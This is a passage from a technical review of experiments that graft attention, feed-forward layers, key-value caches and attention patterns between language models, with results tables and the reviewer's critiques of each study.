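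Overtraining might also help explain why the two groups disagree about language. Lee and colleagues trained on 164 million tokens of automata and found that the resulting feed-forward layers did harm. Jiang and colleagues used at most 20 million procedural tokens in their main language tests and found those layers useful. The groups also used different rules and model sizes, so a direct test would have to vary only the length of pretraining.

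In a more realistic test, Friedemann and colleagues trained the model on a rule, then on 250,000 unlabelled molecules, and then on the final task. Starting with reversal still lowered the lipophilicity error by 4.8%. On a dataset of 642 molecules, four of the five rules raised the average error, though the results varied too much between runs to be reliable. These tests transferred all the layers, so they don't show whether transferring attention alone would still help after the extra training stage.

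## Joining attention and feed-forward layers from two trained language models

Shinnick and colleagues trained all the weights of their combined model after joining its parts, so the parts could adapt to each other. Other researchers have joined parts of trained language models and tested the result without further training. How well the parts fit depends largely on how closely the models are related. Two models fine-tuned from the same original encode information in nearly the same way, whereas separately trained models usually have residual streams that are rotated relative to each other.

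### One model at two points in training

The most closely related models to combine are two saved versions of the same model. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) concerns a stage of training at which language models score below chance on a test. The researchers took the query, key, value and output weights of one head from a later version of the model and copied them into the same head in the version saved at the low point. They left all other weights, including those in the feed-forward layers, unchanged.

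The copied head then computed its own pattern from the earlier model's residual stream. Accuracy reached 69% in a model with 160 million parameters, 89% with 410 million and 81% with a billion. The single head closed 35%, 68% and 41% of the gap between the earlier and later versions, respectively, measured by the logits of the possible answers. Attention weights from late in training can therefore work with feed-forward layers from earlier in the same run.

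### Which weights a newly learned fact needs

In *Dynamic Weight Grafting*, Nief, Reber and colleagues (2025) studied how fine-tuned models recall new facts. They fine-tuned four models with 1.2 to 2.8 billion parameters on about 10,000 short texts about invented films and the actors in them. They then gave the models prompts such as "Brad Pitt starred in a movie with" and checked whether the right co-star was among the five most likely next tokens.

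A language model can process a text one token at a time and store each token's keys and values for later tokens to use, so an experimenter can switch weights at any token. Nief and colleagues used the fine-tuned weights only at the actor's name and at the last token, with the original weights everywhere else. Recall was nearly as good as in the fully fine-tuned model. When they swapped the two sets of weights, recall fell almost to zero.

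To separate attention from feed-forward layers at the last token, they compared two fine-tuned models:

- The relation model had read each pair of actors in both orders, for example Tom Cruise with Josh Hartnett and Josh Hartnett with Tom Cruise.
- The task model had read each pair in only one order. Language models that learn a relation in one order usually can't recall it in the other, so this model knew the form of the sentence but not the answer to the reversed question.

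They then moved parts of the relation model into the task model at the last token. In Gemma and Llama, moving the attention output weights and the feed-forward layers worked nearly as well as moving all the attention and feed-forward weights. Moving the feed-forward layers alone was not enough. Leaving out the output weights lowered accuracy by 29% in Gemma and 41% in Llama.

The formula for a head's output, A V W_O, helps explain this. The task model had been trained on sentences of the same form, so its query and key weights could already make the last token attend to the actor's name, and its value weights could retrieve information from that name. The model lacked only the step from "Josh Hartnett" to "Tom Cruise". Nief and colleagues conclude that feed-forward layers near the end of the model perform this step, and that the output weights convert the information into a form that triggers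 it.

The original pretrained model had not been fine-tuned on such sentences. When Nief and colleagues used it as the receiving model, it also needed the task model's query, key and value weights at both the actor's name and the last token. Attention from one fine-tuned model did work with feed-forward layers from another in their experiment, but both models had started from the same weights and been fine-tuned on the same kind of sentence.

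The result does not mean that recall needs little attention. Earlier researchers found that deleting attention harmed recall more than deleting feed-forward layers did. The two findings are compatible because grafting reveals only where the two models differ, while deletion also removes the routing they share. Recall from the last token alone was also much weaker in GPT-2 XL and Pythia than in the other two models.

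### Swapping whole layers between a maths model and a language model

Bandarkar, Muller and colleagues (2024), in *Layer Swapping for Zero-Shot Cross-Lingual Transfer in Large Language Models*, combined two fine-tuned copies of Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers. One copy was trained on maths problems in English, and the other on general instructions in Swahili, Telugu, Bengali or Japanese. They wanted a model that could do maths in the second language without being trained on maths in that language.

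They took the first three to five layers and up to two of the last layers from the language copy, and the rest from the maths copy. They averaged the two copies' token embeddings and final output weights. Without further training, the combined models did 10% better on average on school maths problems in the four languages than the separate copies and other merged models.

In an earlier test, Bandarkar and colleagues took a copy of the model trained on maths and reset its first five and last two layers to their original values. The copy was still as good at maths, which suggested that those layers could be swapped for ones trained on something else.

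The swap moved each layer's attention and feed-forward parts together. In the early layers, fine-tuning on a language had changed mainly the attention weights, and it had hardly changed the feed-forward weights until the last few layers. The copies fine-tuned on maths had changed little in the first half of their layers. So swapping the early layers probably brought in new attention weights with nearly the original feed-forward weights, which is close to moving attention alone.

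Bandarkar and colleagues expected a mismatch where layers from different copies met, so they tried averaging the weights of the layers in between. This gave no significant benefit. They think the copies had not trained long enough to diverge, and that longer training would make the averaged layers necessary.

### Feed-forward experts around common attention

Some researchers train feed-forward layers separately to join them later. They use a mixture of experts, a design in which each layer has several feed-forward networks, called experts. A small component called the router scores the experts for each token. The layer runs only the highest-scoring experts and adds up their outputs, weighted by score. The router determines which feed-forward weights process a token but doesn't affect which tokens send information to which.

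*Branch-Train-MiX* (2024) copied one language model several times and trained each copy on a different subject. It then kept the copies' feed-forward layers as separate experts in a joined model, averaged the attention weights and trained the joined model further. The attention weights had changed in every copy, so no expert had worked with the averaged weights before. The further training gave the experts a chance to adapt to them.

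Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025), in *FlexOlmo*, held attention fixed instead. They wanted organisations to contribute to a model without sharing their data, which rules out joint training on everybody's data afterwards. Each contributor works as follows:

1. Start from a public model and make two copies of its feed-forward layers.
2. Freeze the attention layers and one of the copies.
3. Train the other copy on private data, along with the router's vector for that expert.

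To join the experts, Shi and colleagues place them around the frozen attention and stack their router vectors into one table. They also lower the new experts' scores slightly, because each was trained with the public expert as its only alternative. The joined model needs no further training, though contributors can tune the router on public text.

With seven extra datasets, including news, code and academic papers, the joined model did 41% better than the public model on average over 31 tasks. Much of this could come from the extra data. A more informative comparison is with other ways of merging models trained on the same datasets, and the gain over those was 10.1%. When Shi and colleagues let each expert train freely, the experts became too different from one another to merge well. But the successful method froze both the attention and the public expert, so we can't tell from this comparison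 how much each contributed.

These experts had also been trained with the attention they later used. The result resembles Li and colleagues' finding that new feed-forward layers can learn to use a vision model's routing. It also shows that experts trained separately with the same attention can work together.

### Stitching models through their vocabulary

Models that started from different random weights need a translation between their residual streams. Dar, Geva and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space*, derived one from the models' token vectors, without running either model on any text. Write E_A for the matrix of model A's token vectors, with one column per token, and E_B for model B's. A vector x from A's residual stream becomes

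x E_A E_B⁻¹

in B's encoding. The first multiplication gives x a score for every token in the vocabulary. The second finds the vector in B that has the same scores.

Suppose the vocabulary has only two words. In A, "red" is (1, 0) and "blue" is (0, 1), so the vector (3, 2) scores 3 for "red" and 2 for "blue". B is a copy of A rotated by a quarter turn, so its "red" is (0, 1) and its "blue" is (−1, 0). The only vector in B with the scores 3 and 2 is (−2, 3), which is (3, 2) rotated by the same quarter turn. A real vocabulary has far more tokens than a vector has numbers, so usually no vector matches all the scores, and a pseudo-inverse gives the vector whose scores come closest.

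Dar and colleagues used this translation to join a pretrained BERT model to layers from another that had also been trained to classify film reviews. The stitched classifier reached 70% accuracy without further training in only 30% of attempts. Guessing would give about 50%, so the translation carries some usable information. The stitch joins whole layers at one depth, so it doesn't test one model's attention with the other's feed-forward layers.

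### A failed translation between Pythia models

A translation fitted to the models' activations can look much better and still fail. In *A Negative Result on Cross-Model Activation Transfer in a Pythia Multi-Hop Setting*, Zhang and Xin (2026) trained a linear map from the residual stream of Pythia-160M to that of Pythia-410M, at about two thirds of each model's depth. The two models split text into the same tokens. After all vectors were scaled to the same length, the translated vectors had an average cosine similarity of 0.97 with the larger model's own.

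Zhang and Xin then inserted the translated vectors into the larger model while it answered 396 multi-step reasoning questions. The table gives the percentage of responses that contained the correct answer.

| Change to the larger model | Correct (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 8.84 |
| Its own vectors taken out and put back | 8.84 |
| Translated vectors added at low strength | 9.26 |
| Translated vectors blended with its own | 4.88 |
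| Translated vectors in place of its own | 0.25 |
| The same, rescaled to the right length | 0.76 |
| Random vectors of the right length | 0.00 |

The second row rules out a fault in the insertion method. Rescaling the vectors hardly helped, so their length explains little of the failure. A cosine of 0.97 corresponds to an angle of about 13 degrees, which leaves an error about 23% as long as the vector. If the vectors of different texts have a large part in common, the differences that matter for an answer may be no bigger than this error.

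Zhang and Xin limit their conclusion to this pair of models, this task, one depth and a linear map. The experiment is also poorly suited to showing a benefit, because the larger model answered only 35 questions correctly by itself and text written by the smaller model didn't help it either. Replacing the larger model's vectors still clearly did harm.

### Converting one model's stored keys and values

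Heo, Shafipour and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Model KV Cache Transfer in LLM Families*, had more success with keys and values than Zhang and Xin had with the residual stream. When a service switches models in mid-conversation, the new model has to process the entire conversation again to compute its own keys and values. To avoid this, Heo and colleagues converted the first model's stored keys and values for the new model to use.

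They fitted a separate linear map for every key head and value head of the receiving model:

1. Run both models on 500 web texts of 1,024 tokens each and record their keys and values.
2. Undo the position-dependent rotation of the keys, so that the map doesn't depend on where a token stands.
3. For each layer of the receiving model, choose the layers of the source model that best predict its keys and values.
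4. Fit the map by ridge regression, which finds the smallest squared error while discouraging very large weights.
5. When using the map, rotate the converted keys again in the way the receiving model expects.

The receiving model then attends to the earlier text using its own queries and the converted keys and values, so its attention pattern depends on both models. Its weights, including those in its feed-forward layers, stay the same.

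The table gives the receiving model's accuracy with converted keys and values, as a percentage of its accuracy with its own. The second column averages five benchmarks. The third is a stricter average that sets guessing at 0% and the model's own accuracy at 100%. GSM8K is a set of school maths problems that the model solves step by step.

| Source and receiving model | Average | Above guessing | HellaSwag | MMLU | GSM8K |
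|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 14B to 32B | 97.6 | 96.3 | 97.6 | 95.0 | 95.6 |
| Qwen3, 8B to 32B | 87.5 | 80.7 | 95.2 | 88.5 | 68.8 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B to 70B | 72.8 | 62.9 | 94.4 | 73.3 | 18.2 |
| Ministral 3, 3B to 8B | 76.2 | 65.9 | 93.3 | 69.4 | 36.6 |
| Ministral 3, 3B to 14B | 44.2 | 14.7 | 68.0 | 32.0 | 3.2 |
| Ministral 3, 8B to 14B | 41.6 | 11.1 | 58.7 | 32.7 | 1.6 |

HellaSwag scores overstate how well the joined models work. The Llama pair kept 94% of its accuracy on HellaSwag but only 18% on the maths problems, where one wrong step can spoil the answer. Four of the six pairs kept at least 73% of their accuracy on average, and the other two did little better than guessing.

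Heo and colleagues found that errors in the converted keys did more harm when they fell in directions that affect the attention scores. The size of the error doesn't explain which pairs fail. For example, if the receiving model's query is (1, 0) and the correct key is (3, 1), the score is 3. A converted key of (3, 5) has an error of length 4 but still gives a score of 3, while (1, 1) has an error only half as long but lowers the score to 1. On the two failing pairs, they replaced the linear map with a small neural network, which moved the errors away from the harmful directions and raised the HellaSwag results from 68.0% to 92.3% and from 58.7% to 95.5%. They don't report the other benchmarks for this version, so it may still fail on the maths problems.

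Using several source layers appears to matter a great deal. For the best Qwen pair, one source layer explained 56% of the variance in the keys and 32% in the values, while eight layers explained 79% of the variance in the keys. In a version that left the rotation in the keys, MMLU accuracy fell from 77.7% with eight source layers to 26.1% with one, close to guessing, or to 51.3% with one layer and plain regression. This may be one reason Zhang and Xin's translation, which drew on a single layer, failed badly. Another may be that they overwrote the larger model's residual stream, whereas new tokens in the key-value experiment kept their own residual streams.

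The maps contain 1 to 3.4 billion numbers, as many as a small language model, so even a good conversion doesn't show that the two encodings differ only by something simple like a rotation. The experiments cover only models from the same family with the same number and size of key heads.

### One language model's patterns in another

In all these experiments, the receiving model either has weights related to the source model's or gets more than routing. Zhao, Li and Zhao (2025) ran a more direct test in *IAM*, using a small language model's attention patterns in a separately trained large one without changing the large model's weights. Li and colleagues' vision experiments also copied attention patterns, but they trained the student to use them.

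The large model was Qwen2-72B, which has 80 layers, and the small one was Qwen2-0.5B or Qwen2-7B. The method works as follows:

1. Both models read up to 100 tokens of the prompt and compute their own patterns.
2. For each head of the large model, a program finds the head of the small model whose pattern has the highest cosine similarity. Several large heads may share the same small one.
3. From then on, the heads in the chosen layers of the large model use the matched heads' patterns. They keep their own value and output weights and no longer need queries or keys.

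When Zhao and colleagues did this in the second half of the layers, perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 8.5 to 11.2 (a 32% increase) with patterns from the 7B model and to 13.2 (55%) with patterns from the 0.5B model. The large model remained usable, so its existing feed-forward layers could work with routing from another model. When the program chose matches by correlation instead of cosine similarity, perplexity went above 140 with either small model. Such a large difference is surprising because the two measures are closely related.

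Zhao and colleagues also replaced the patterns in eight layers at a time. The table gives accuracy on MMLU, where guessing would score 25%, and scores on HotpotQA, which requires finding answers in several passages. They normalised the HotpotQA scores, apparently so that the unaltered model scores 1.

| Layers with borrowed patterns | MMLU (%) | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|
| 1–8 | 56.7 | 0.39 |
| 9–16 | 54.4 | 0.42 |
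| 17–24 | 81.6 | 0.92 |
| 25–32 | 80.2 | 1.28 |
| 33–40 | 81.9 | 1.31 |
| 41–48 | 78.4 | 0.56 |
| 49–56 | 67.8 | 0.78 |
| 57–64 | 74.1 | 1.11 |
| 65–72 | 83.0 | 0.91 |
| 73–80 | 81.5 | 1.03 |

Borrowed patterns did serious damage in the first sixteen layers, even though the early patterns, apart from those in the first two layers, had some of the closest matches. Zhao and colleagues suspect that early errors build up through all the later layers. In layers 41–48, borrowed patterns did little harm on MMLU but nearly halved the HotpotQA score, as one would expect if those layers retrieve information from the text. However, the scores well above 1 are hard to explain and suggest the HotpotQA results are noisy.

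The large model did almost as well as before on four kinds of test when its attention patterns were replaced with the smaller model's in the 30% of layers where this worked best. In the Llama family, where patterns from a 1B model were used in a 70B model, only the last layers could take the replacement without much loss in performance.

In a further step, Zhao and colleagues trained the small model so that its patterns suited the large one better. They write that this lowered perplexity, but their figures are the other way round:

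| Share of layers replaced | 10% | 20% | 40% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled as untrained | 8.47 | 8.72 | 9.74 | 10.32 |
| Labelled as trained | 8.53 | 8.84 | 10.34 | 11.99 |

They may have exchanged the labels by mistake. Their results also conflict on the effect of replacing the last eight layers, which is 10% of the model. Perplexity is almost unchanged here, but their figures for single groups of eight layers put it at about 12. It is therefore uncertain exactly how much borrowing patterns raises perplexity.

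It is also unclear how much of the borrowed routing depends on content. One head of Qwen2-0.5B was the usual match for more than 1,200 of the large model's 5,120 heads. Its pattern is probably an attention sink, since it suits almost a quarter of all heads, and a template that always attends to the first token might work equally well. Zhao and colleagues didn't compare the borrowed patterns with such a template or with deleting the heads. Sinks could also explain much of the 0.954 average similarity between the matched patterns of Qwen2-7B and Qwen2-72B.

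The two models are also not fully independent, because they come from the same developer and learned from the same texts. Zhao and colleagues note that developers sometimes train small models to imitate larger ones. Between Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen2-72B, the average similarity of the best matches was only 0.568. Zhao and colleagues didn't try to run one of those models on the other's patterns, because the two split text into different tokens.

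### Different tokenisers, layers and head order

Two models that split a text differently produce attention patterns of different sizes. For example, one model might split "unhappy dog" into "un", "happy" and "dog", and another into "unhappy" and "dog". If the last token in the first model puts weights of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 on the three tokens, adding the first two gives 0.5 and 0.5 for the second model. The opposite conversion is harder, because the second pattern doesn't show how to divide the weight on "unhappy" between its two pieces. Zhao and colleagues compared Llama with Qwen by keeping only the tokens that matched, which is enough to measure similarity but would leave gaps in a running model. Dar and colleagues' translation needs a common vocabulary for a different reason, since it compares the scores of the same tokens in both models.

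A difference in the number of layers is less of an obstacle. The pattern-copying method searches all layers of the small model for a match, and the key-value method combines several source layers for each receiving layer. But both methods require running the two models on the same text first.

Fine-tuning leaves every head in its place, so weight grafting and layer swapping between fine-tuned copies don't require matching heads. In separately trained models, similar heads appear in different places. Zhao and colleagues match them by comparing their attention patterns on each new prompt, so the large model's own query and key weights still help choose its routing. They found that the matches mostly stayed the same while the model wrote up to 500 tokens. They also recorded each head's most common match on Wikipedia text, but don't report running the model with those matches fixed in advance.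 That test would show whether the large model could work without its own query and key weights.

Borrowing patterns has limited practical benefit too. A layer that borrows its patterns doesn't need to store keys, but it must still store values. Borrowing in half the layers therefore saves a quarter of the memory for keys and values, or about 22% after counting the memory the small model uses for its own. The method also has to compute complete attention patterns, so it can't use FlashAttention, a widely used routine that saves time and memory by never storing them.
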